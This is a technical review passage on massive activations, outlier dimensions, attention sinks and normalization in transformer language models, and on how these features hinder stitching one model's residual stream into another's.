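# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and normalization as obstacles to a shared residual stream

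## What is the residual stream, and what would it take for two models to share one?

The residual stream is the set of vectors that a transformer language model carries from its first layer to its last, one for each piece of the input text. Every component of the model takes its input from these vectors and adds its output to them, so they hold what the model has computed so far. Separately trained transformers can end up with residual streams that have much in common. In several experiments, researchers have run the lower layers of one model, passed the vectors through a simple conversion, and used the upper layers of another model to finish the text.

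The match is incomplete. In many models, a few entries of these vectors are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and the positions and sizes of these large entries differ from model to model. Before a component reads a vector, a step called normalization rescales it by an amount that depends mostly on the large entries.

### Tokens, blocks and the stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. Many models first add a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker with no content, in front of the text. The entries of a vector are its coordinates, also called dimensions, channels or features. The number of coordinates, d, is the model's width and is usually several thousand.

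A stack of blocks then updates the vectors. An attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, then adds up information from all of them using those weights, which sum to one. A feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to width d. A layer is one attention block followed by one feed-forward block.

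Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector depends on that token alone. If every text starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is the same in every text. This first position often receives much of the model's attention. The attention maps in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) show the beginning-of-text marker as a persistent attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning.

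Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each block as reading from the residual stream and writing back to it by addition. In the now standard "pre-norm" design, the update is

h′ = h + F(Norm(h))

where h is the vector before the block, F is the block, and Norm is the normalization step. The block works on a normalized copy, while the stream itself stays unnormalized. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, spell out what follows from this. The vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of all block outputs so far, so a very large value from an early block stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative. After the last block, one more normalization and one more matrix turn each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores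 give the probabilities of the next token.

Massive activations are extreme values, often thousands of times the typical size, that appear in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens, most often the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from one hidden state of LLaMA2-13B, where coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token's vector had magnitudes of 1,264 and 781. No other entry at any token exceeded 51 in magnitude, and the median was about 0.4.

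An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large or variable on most tokens. One example is coordinate 1572 of Qwen3-Next, which *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) singles out even though that model has no prominent massive activations.

### The two normalization formulas

RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen model families use, divides a vector by the typical size of its entries:

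RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / r, with r = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The number r is the root mean square of the entries. The gain gᵢ is a learned factor, one for each coordinate. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root so that they never divide by zero.) The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean:

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · (hᵢ − m) / s + βᵢ

Here m is the mean of the entries, s is their standard deviation, and βᵢ is a learned offset. With all gains at one and all offsets at zero, RMSNorm turns the vector (1, −1, 1, 5) into roughly (0.38, −0.38, 0.38, 1.89), and LayerNorm turns it into roughly (−0.23, −1.15, −0.23, 1.61). Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesizing that models do not need to subtract the mean. They found that it performed comparably to LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model.

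RMSNorm returns the same output if every entry of h grows tenfold, so a block's output doesn't depend on the length of the vector it reads. The block adds this output to the unnormalized vector, so the longer that vector is, the less its direction changes. If a stitch gets the direction right but the length wrong, the next block will still compute the correct output, but the blocks after it will read vectors with the wrong direction.

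Each normalization layer has its own gains, which belong to the block that reads from the stream. A matrix multiplication comes directly after the gains, so one can multiply them into that matrix and drop them from the formula without changing the model's output, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues do. Two models could in principle have identical streams but quite different gains.

### Stitching

A stitch is a map that carries the residual stream of model A, at layer a, into model B at layer b. Model A runs up to layer a, the map converts the vector at each position, and the remaining layers of B finish the computation. Most work uses an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

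h ↦ hP + c

With h written as a row of d_A numbers, P is a matrix with d_A rows and d_B columns, and c has d_B entries. The same P and c apply at every token. For two models of width 4,096, P has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the billions of weights in each model. The map is deliberately small because a powerful enough map could do the computation that model A is supposed to do, and the experiment would then reveal little about A.

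The method comes from computer vision. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Without any conversion between the two parts, the joined networks got more than 99 percent of images wrong. With a learned linear layer at the join, swapping the first layer left the error at 43 percent, the same as in the original network. Swapping the first five layers raised the error to 50 percent when both networks had been trained on the same images, and to 65 percent when the lower one had been trained on photographs of places.

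*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) took up the idea and gave it a standard measure, the stitching penalty, which is the loss of the joined network minus the loss of the network that supplies the top. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty, measured in error, was at most about 3 percent. The paper also reports stitching an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, which is good evidence that the stitching layer was not doing the learning itself.

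Later studies tested language models. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, mostly at middle layers. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tried models from different makers and found that affine maps worked only at the final one or two layers. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined a transformer to a recurrent model, which carries a fixed-size memory along the text, and got usable results well before the last layers, both with a small nonlinear adapter and with affine maps. Its two models shared a tokenizer and a pretraining corpus, as did Chen and colleagues' pairs. This may explain part of the disagreement with Gorbett and Jana, whose pairs often used different tokenizers.

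### Two ways to judge a stitch

Reconstruction error measures how far the converted vector is from B's own vector at layer b for the same text. It is usually the mean squared difference over all coordinates. Papers often report it as the fraction of variance explained, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always guessing B's average vector.

The other test is to let B finish the computation and measure the joined model's next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. For example, when Chen and colleagues stitched GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, the joined model had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one.

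The two tests can give conflicting results. Reconstruction error adds up the squared error in every coordinate, whether or not B uses it. In one of Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, on flipped images, the maps with smaller reconstruction error gave worse classifications from the third layer on.

The joined model's loss has a different weakness when researchers also use it to fit the map. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reached high accuracy by stitching together distant layers of small image networks, which should have had little in common. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a stricter check by stitching together layers of the same network to see which matched best. In small vision transformers, a layer matched itself best only 24 percent of the time when the maps were fitted to the task loss, but always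 did when they were fitted to reconstruction error. Their explanation is that a map trained on the task can produce vectors unlike any the receiving network normally gets, which happen to lead to right answers.

Both studies used small image classifiers, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain. The sensible precaution is to fit the maps on one criterion and evaluate them on the other. Chen and colleagues did this by fitting their maps to reconstruction error, with an extra term that pushed the maps in the two directions to invert each other, and then reporting next-token loss.

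### Three senses of compatibility

"Sharing a residual stream" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

In the strictest sense, models A and B share a residual stream if B's blocks can use A's vectors unchanged. Separately trained models almost never meet this condition, for a reason that has little to do with what they have learned. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that one can rotate the entire residual stream of an RMSNorm model without changing its outputs. Given a rotation matrix Q, one multiplies the token vectors and every block's output by Q, and every block's input matrix and the final scoring matrix by the inverse of Q. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so RMSNorm (with the gains already folded into the matrices) divides by the same r as before, and Q and its inverse cancel wherever a block reads the stream. The rotated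 model gives the same outputs as the original, but the original cannot use its vectors without converting them.

The theorem does not apply directly to LayerNorm models, because subtracting the mean treats one direction differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues make it apply by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the theorem fails for models that also normalize each block's output with learned gains.

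The second sense is that vectors pass after an affine map. This is what stitching tests, and it is a matter of degree.

In the third sense, no vector passes at all. The geometries of the two streams merely score as similar. A common score is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which runs from 0 to 1. Feed the same n tokens to both models, stack the vectors into tables X and Y with n rows each, and subtract the mean of every column. Then

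CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when pairs of tokens with a large inner product in one model also have a large inner product in the other. A mutual nearest-neighbour score asks instead what share of each token's closest neighbours the two models have in common.

Rotating either stream leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate changes it, even though an affine map could undo the stretch exactly. The second and third senses can therefore lead to different conclusions, and in practice they do. Kotama and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.05 between corresponding layers of their two models, while affine maps explained about half of the variance in each direction. These results are not fully comparable, because they rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before fitting the maps but computed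 CKA on the raw vectors. That difference in scaling matters when a few coordinates are much larger than the others.

### What an affine map can absorb

Because P can be any matrix of the right shape, an affine map can undo a rotation, reorder coordinates that the two models number differently, and rescale each coordinate separately. Adding c corrects constant offsets. An affine map can only partly handle differences in width, because a stitch from a narrow model into a wide one can reach only part of the wide model's space.

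Massive activations are an obstacle because they depend on the token, while P and c do not. A coordinate that was always a thousand times larger in B than in A should be harmless, since a single entry of P would correct it. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, and also at the first period or line break in LLaMA2-7B. A stitch from the 13B model into the 7B model would have to produce a huge entry at that period from a vector that has none. It could do so only by greatly amplifying some faint signal, and the same amplification would apply at every other token.

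When a map is fitted to minimize squared error, a slightly better estimate of one spike at the first token also reduces that error more than getting every other coordinate right. A 3 percent error on an entry of 1,264 has a square of about 1,440. If all 5,120 coordinates of LLaMA2-13B had the median size of 0.4, their squares would add up to about 820. Precision on the spike does matter, because B's next normalization divides every coordinate by an r that depends mostly on the spike.

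## What are massive activations, and how do they create attention sinks?

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the first systematic survey of massive activations in 2024. They loosely defined an entry of the residual stream as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. They found massive activations in Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Falcon, MPT, Phi-2 and GPT-2 models.

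Massive activations appear at only a few coordinates, which do not depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B they are 1415 and 2533, and in Mixtral-8x7B they are 2070 and 3398. For a short sentence, each layer of LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 entries, of which at most four are massive. The largest entry was about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

The tokens that carry these values, called spike tokens, follow a looser pattern. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, the only spike token is the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike tokens are the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also include other punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

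Within one model, the values of massive activations hardly change from text to text. Across 100 sequences, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1 percent of the mean.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needs these entries by changing them in the layer where they first appear and then running the remaining layers as usual. When they set the four massive entries of LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss) became infinite on all three test corpora. Average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, below the roughly 40 percent expected from guessing. Zeroing four entries of median size did no harm. When they instead set the massive entries to their average values, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy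 barely changed, at 68.94 percent.

So the model depends heavily on these entries, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. In principle, a stitch could insert them as constants at the right tokens.

### The life cycle of a spike

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear all at once in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them block by block in several Llama and Qwen models and found the same three stages in each.

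A spike token's entries are of ordinary size until one or two early blocks, called step-up blocks, write the spike. Residual addition then carries the spike through the blocks in between, whose own contributions to the spike coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few step-down blocks write values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which returns the sum to the normal range. For example, if the step-up block adds 2,500 to a coordinate, a typical block in between might change it by 2.5 to 25, and the step-down block then adds roughly −2,500.

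### Why the same coordinates fire together

Both the step-up and the step-down blocks are usually feed-forward blocks. Llama and Qwen models use a gated kind, called SwiGLU, with three weight matrices. Let x be the normalized vector that the block reads. Each hidden unit i of the block has two input weight vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, and an output weight wₖᵢ for every coordinate k of the residual stream. The block adds this amount to coordinate k:

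F(x)ₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ · SiLU(aᵢ·x) · (bᵢ·x)

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In the step-up block of Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves the values of spike tokens nearly unchanged. Dropping it from the formula gives

F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx, with Uₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ

This is a quadratic form, meaning every term multiplies two entries of x. Since xᵀUₖx is a number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀUₖᵀx, so replacing Uₖ with the symmetric matrix Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2 doesn't change the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output is the sum of the squared components of x along those eigenvectors, weighted by the eigenvalues.

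For most coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike coordinates of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Call it λₖ, and call its eigenvector s, with length one. Then

F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s. The last step holds because RMSNorm gives every vector the length √d once the gains are folded into the matrices. (The corresponding line in the paper has √d · cos θ, which does not follow from the square before it.)

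Because cos θ is squared, the step-up block produces an enormous spike only for the few tokens whose vectors point roughly along s. In Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, a vector pointing in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so the block's output at coordinate k is about λₖ. For a vector with a cosine of 0.5, the output is 1,024 times as large.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they fire together. It also fixes the ratio between any two spike coordinates k and l at λₖ/λₗ, because the factor d · cos²θ is the same for both and cancels. The measurements of Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this well. The four massive entries they list for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the two larger entries belong to one token and the two smaller to the other, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68.

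Judging from the weights, the shared direction may come from a single hidden unit. Certain hidden units have unusually large output weights to the spike coordinates, and their input vectors aᵢ and bᵢ are nearly parallel. A unit with parallel input vectors computes a single square. If one such unit feeds all the spike coordinates, its input vector sets the direction s and its output weights set the ratios. Which coordinates spike would then be arbitrary, and there would be no reason to expect the same ones in two separately trained models.

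### Which tokens become spike tokens

The step-up block can amplify any vector that points along s. The first token's vector does because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is one whatever the text, so each early attention block applies a fixed matrix to its normalized vector, and these matrices turn the vector toward s.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested how general this is by putting every token in the vocabulary in first position. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98 percent of the tokens became spike tokens in that position, but they rarely did so later in a text. The exceptions in first position were mostly rare characters whose embeddings (the vectors in the model's token table) had barely changed from their random starting values.

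Periods and line breaks develop massive activations in much the same way as the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the gain vectors of the early normalization layers, so they come out of normalization larger than other tokens. Many early heads then make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, and the same kind of fixed matrix acts on them. This alone does not explain why only the first period or line break spikes in LLaMA2-7B, since later ones have the same embedding.

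### From spike to sink

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the normalized vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the inner product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values.

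Normalization shrinks all other coordinates of a spike token to nearly zero, since the spike dominates the divisor r. This leaves a sparse vector with a few large entries. The ratio between these entries is fixed, so the vector is nearly the same for every spike token. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different spike tokens vary before the step-up block, but their cosine similarity rises to almost one after it. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same input for the first word of a text as for a period in the middle of it.

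Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same constancy in Qwen3-4B, even though this model doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token and so the first token differs from text to text. Once the spike had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in almost the same direction across questions, mathematics problems and stories.

A constant input gives a constant key. The key is the normalized vector times the head's key matrix, and with only a few nonzero entries the product uses only a few rows of that matrix:

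key ≈ Σ xᵢ · (row i of the key matrix), summed over the spike coordinates i

So a head can learn one direction for the spike token's key and position its queries relative to it. In heads that show a sink, queries from ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest score almost regardless of the text. In heads without a sink, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys.

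The size of the spike does not directly affect the attention score. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B had a much longer residual vector than the other tokens, but much shorter keys and values. Its scores were high because its key made a small angle with the queries.

Since the spike token's value vector is also nearly constant, a head that attends to it adds nearly the same vector at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw this in LLaMA2-7B with the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where "Summer" and the first period were the spike tokens. Their combined contribution to the attention output was almost identical at every position, like a bias term. The researchers then trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head to act as an explicit bias. It performed as well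 as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations.

### What sinks are good for

An attention head's weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. If it puts the weight on a token with a short value vector, little is added to its output. Gu and colleagues tested the role of the sum by training models with a sigmoid function in place of softmax, so that each weight depended only on its own score. No sinks emerged in these models, which had up to a billion parameters.

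*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the main explanation of why it would help a model to have so many heads do nothing. Attention blends the vectors of different tokens. Over many layers and long texts, too much blending would make the vectors so similar that the model could no longer tell the tokens apart. A sink slows this blending by letting heads do nothing.

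They support the argument with a bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ Cᴸ · Σ (product of the weights along a path from i to j)

The sum runs over all paths by which information can travel from i to j, one step per layer, and C is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The weights combine all heads and include a term for the residual connection, which lets information stay at the same token. Suppose 80 percent of attention moves to a sink, leaving 20 percent for the other tokens. Every attention step between two ordinary tokens then has a fifth of its former weight, and a path with three such steps has 1/125 of its former weight. The true effect may not fall when its upper bound does, so the argument also needs experimental support.

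In one experiment, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they left out the beginning-of-sequence token, which normally serves as the sink. But leaving out the token may also damage the model in other ways, which could explain some of the extra spread. In a small model they trained with this token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

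One Gemma head gives more direct evidence that sinks switch heads off. It attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example and the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

If sinks limit blending, larger models should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average, compared with 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. This trend fits the prediction, but three models from one family are a small sample.

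The evidence is mixed on whether training on longer texts produces more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens, and many more as they lengthened the texts to 2,048. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found sinks in 42 percent of heads even with texts of at most 256 tokens, counting a head if some early token got more than 30 percent of its attention on average. With texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the figure was 46 percent. It dropped to 13 percent when they computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens, so that the model was never trained to predict from short contexts. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads that use only nearby words to ignore the rest of the text.

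In both accounts, a sink protects a token from information it doesn't need. The accounts differ on whether long or short texts create the need for this protection, and the results don't settle the question because the models differ so much in size and amount of training.

### Two later accounts of the trigger

The quadratic form explains how a vector along s becomes a spike. Two papers from later in 2026 examine what is special about the vector that reaches the step-up block, and both differ from Sun, Canziani and colleagues on some points.

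Shi and colleagues emphasize the role of the normalization gains. In Qwen3-4B, the spike appears in layer 7. In earlier layers, the normalization before the feed-forward block enlarges all token vectors about equally. In layer 7, it makes the first token's vector much longer than the others because more of that vector's magnitude is in coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference.

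They separated the two contributions by removing one part at a time. Without the normalization step in layer 7, the spike still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still arose in the middle layers and then faded. This second result partly conflicts with the paper's title, because it means other layers can produce at least a temporary spike.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the vector that enters the step-up block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 at that coordinate and less than 2 in magnitude at all its other coordinates, while the other tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894. The coordinate is different in each of the six models examined, and in three of them the spike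 appears when the value is very negative.

In a test of this idea, the step-up block received random vectors with a few very large entries. Its output had massive activations when the largest entry was moved to coordinate 894, but not when it was moved to coordinate 0 or 1742.

Mao and colleagues also object to the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. For first tokens, they measured a cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output of 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. Their own derivation avoids the assumption. Suppose the gating coordinate's value, t, grows while all other entries stay fixed. In hidden units with a positive gate weight for that coordinate, SiLU(aᵢ·x) grows in proportion to t. In units with a negative gate weight, it goes to zero. The second factor, bᵢ·x, also grows in proportion to t, so the output approaches t² times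 a fixed vector.

That fixed vector is a weighted sum of the output weights of the units that stay on. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one hidden unit accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of squared coefficients, and its output weights are concentrated on the spike coordinates. In the other five models, two or three units share this role, and their output weights have similar shapes.

The objection therefore applies to a step in the earlier derivation, but most of the conclusion still holds. The output is still quadratic, and the spike coordinates still move together in fixed ratios. A low similarity across all hidden units is compatible with this, because SiLU only has to act like the identity in the few units that produce the spike.

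The spike and the sink may not depend on coordinate 894 alone. Mao and colleagues overwrote that coordinate of the first token with a range of values and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. It received 89 percent with the original value and close to that for every value down to −2.5, including the values that ordinary tokens have. Its share fell to about 46 percent only at −7.5 and below. Either the first token's other coordinates also help to trigger the spike, or the sink in that layer partly depends on something else. The random-vector test shows that a large value at coordinate 894 is enough to cause a spike, but this test suggests that the sink doesn't require a large value there.

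The two papers also disagree about where the spike begins in some models. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B. Mao and colleagues place it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They may differ because Shi and colleagues compare the lengths of whole vectors, while Mao and colleagues look for single outputs above 100. For Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues agree with Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the spike begins in layer 7.

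The accounts of the trigger could be compatible, because a large gain on one coordinate is a simple way to produce the kind of outlier that Mao and colleagues describe. Anyone with an open model's weights can check whether the gating coordinate has one of the largest gains in its layer.

### Does the spike cause the sink?

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks are a consequence of massive activations and not an artifact of softmax. The sigmoid experiments by Gu and colleagues are evidence against the claim about softmax, at least for models up to a billion parameters. Testing whether massive activations cause sinks requires removing the activations and checking what happens to the sinks.

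Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, ran such a test on three models. Li compared the layer where the first token's residual vector jumps most with the layer where the attention to that token jumps most. Li then clamped the three largest coordinates everywhere in the residual stream, either to zero or to their median in each layer. The table gives the average attention to the first token and the next-token loss before and after clamping.

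| Model | Normalization | Spike appears before sink by | Attention to first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | 2 layers | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 1 layer | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | same layer | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

The spike never came after the sink, which rules out the sink as its cause. Timing alone can't show that the spike causes the sink, and the clamping results differ sharply between models. In Llama-3-8B, clamping almost eliminated the sink but barely changed tokens' attention to themselves and to the previous token. The effect began at layer 3, which fits an early origin of the spike in the Llama 3 family better than an origin in layer 6. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the spike came before the sink, but the sink survived clamping and grew in Pythia.

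The clamping results also give some support to the view that sinks limit blending. Li measured how strongly a head's attention pattern, applied repeatedly, can amplify differences between positions before they die out. In Llama-3-8B, this amplification rose from 1.4 to 7.4 when clamping removed the sink.

Li attributes the difference to the models' design. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating all of each query and key, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The test used only eight sequences, and other coordinates in GPT-2 and Pythia might carry the sink after the top three are removed.

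The loss rose steeply in all three models, whereas clamping random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. Llama's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, so losing the sink can't explain the increase in those models. The clamped coordinates must affect the loss in some other way, possibly at ordinary tokens, since Li clamped them at every position. Clamping every position also makes the test harsher than that of Sun, Chen and colleagues, who changed only the massive entries.

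In models trained from scratch, massive activations and attention sinks don't necessarily occur together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that some changes to normalization shrink the massive activations but leave the sinks in place. In the run that left out short contexts, the largest activation grew from about 3,800 to 38,000, while the share of heads with sinks fell to 13 percent.

For stitching, the cause of the attention sinks matters as much as the size of the activations. If a stitch into Llama-3-8B fails to reproduce the three large coordinates, most of the receiving model's heads should lose their sink and start mixing in information from tokens that would otherwise get little attention. In GPT-2 or Pythia, the same failure would probably leave the sinks intact and harm the model in some other way.

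## What are outlier dimensions, and how do they differ from massive activations?

Outlier dimensions stand out on most tokens, not just a few. They drew attention before massive activations did because they interfere with a common way of saving memory.

Engineers often convert a model's 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. The simplest method scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest becomes 127 and then rounds. If the largest number is 60, every number between −0.23 and 0.23 rounds to zero.

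Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that 8-bit quantization fails in large models because of a few coordinates. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values in only six coordinates, and about 75 percent of token positions had them. Setting these outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, whereas zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1 percent. They therefore kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and converted only the rest to 8 bits.

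The share of layers with outliers jumped from 65 to 100 percent as models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters. But the rise was gradual when Dettmers and colleagues plotted it against perplexity instead of size, so size is probably not the direct cause. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites later work in which outlier dimensions depended on training conditions, including the optimizer.

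### Thresholds

Papers use different criteria to identify outlier dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues used a fixed cut-off for activation size. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) instead compared each coordinate's activations with those of the coordinates around it. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) looked for extreme weights in the normalization layers. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) used the same criterion and added a condition about the damage caused by removing the dimension.

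| Source | What they measured | When a coordinate counts as an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers and colleagues | Inputs to the attention matrices and to the first feed-forward matrix | It reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions |
| Macocco and colleagues | Output of the last layer | Its median magnitude across texts is in the top 1% of all values in the layer |
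| Raman and colleagues | Vectors at several points inside each layer | Its mean is over 4 standard deviations above the overall mean, and its own standard deviation is below 1/3 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Gains and offsets of each layer's final LayerNorm | Both are at least 3 standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers |
| Puccetti and colleagues | The same weights, and accuracy on a language task | Its weights are extreme across layers, and disabling it is at least five times more damaging |

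Some of these thresholds are practical choices. Dettmers and colleagues chose 6 because perplexity no longer got worse once they kept everything above that size in 16 bits. They set the two percentages so that they would find exactly one outlier dimension in their smallest model. Kovaleva and colleagues loosened their rule to 2 standard deviations for one model and to a third of the layers for another.

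Definitions based on weights can also pick out unusually small gains. In BERT-base, coordinate 381 is an outlier dimension, yet it has the smallest of all 768 gains in layers 4 to 9. This may be because the coordinate is so large before normalization that the model learns to scale it down.

### Comparison with massive activations

| | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A few, usually the first token and sometimes punctuation | Most tokens |
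| Size | Above 100, and about 1,000 times the median or more | Often above 6, and up to about 20 times other coordinates |
| Depth | Appear in an early layer and disappear near the end | Present in many layers, with a mostly separate set in the last one |
| Coordinates per model | A few | From 2 in BERT-base to 38 in the last layer of a Qwen model |
| Function | Act as constants and, in some models, sustain attention sinks | Often favour frequent words in the last layer; less clear elsewhere |

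Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations and outlier dimensions are different phenomena. A massive activation is a single number at a particular coordinate and token, while an outlier dimension is one coordinate across all tokens. The researchers applied the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues to 100 texts and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions contained massive activations.

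The lack of overlap partly follows from the definitions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a coordinate must exceed 6 at about 245 of them to count as an outlier dimension, so one that is large only at the first token cannot qualify. The test does show that the spike coordinates are fairly small at most other tokens.

Outlier dimensions are less clearly separate from massive activations when they are defined by weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that found an extreme normalization weight at coordinate 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, one of the model's two spike coordinates. Setting this weight to zero severely damaged the model.

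Outlier dimensions can occur without prominent massive activations, as in Qwen3-Next. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same in a masked autoencoder for images, where coordinate 927 was large at every token.

### Outliers in BERT and RoBERTa

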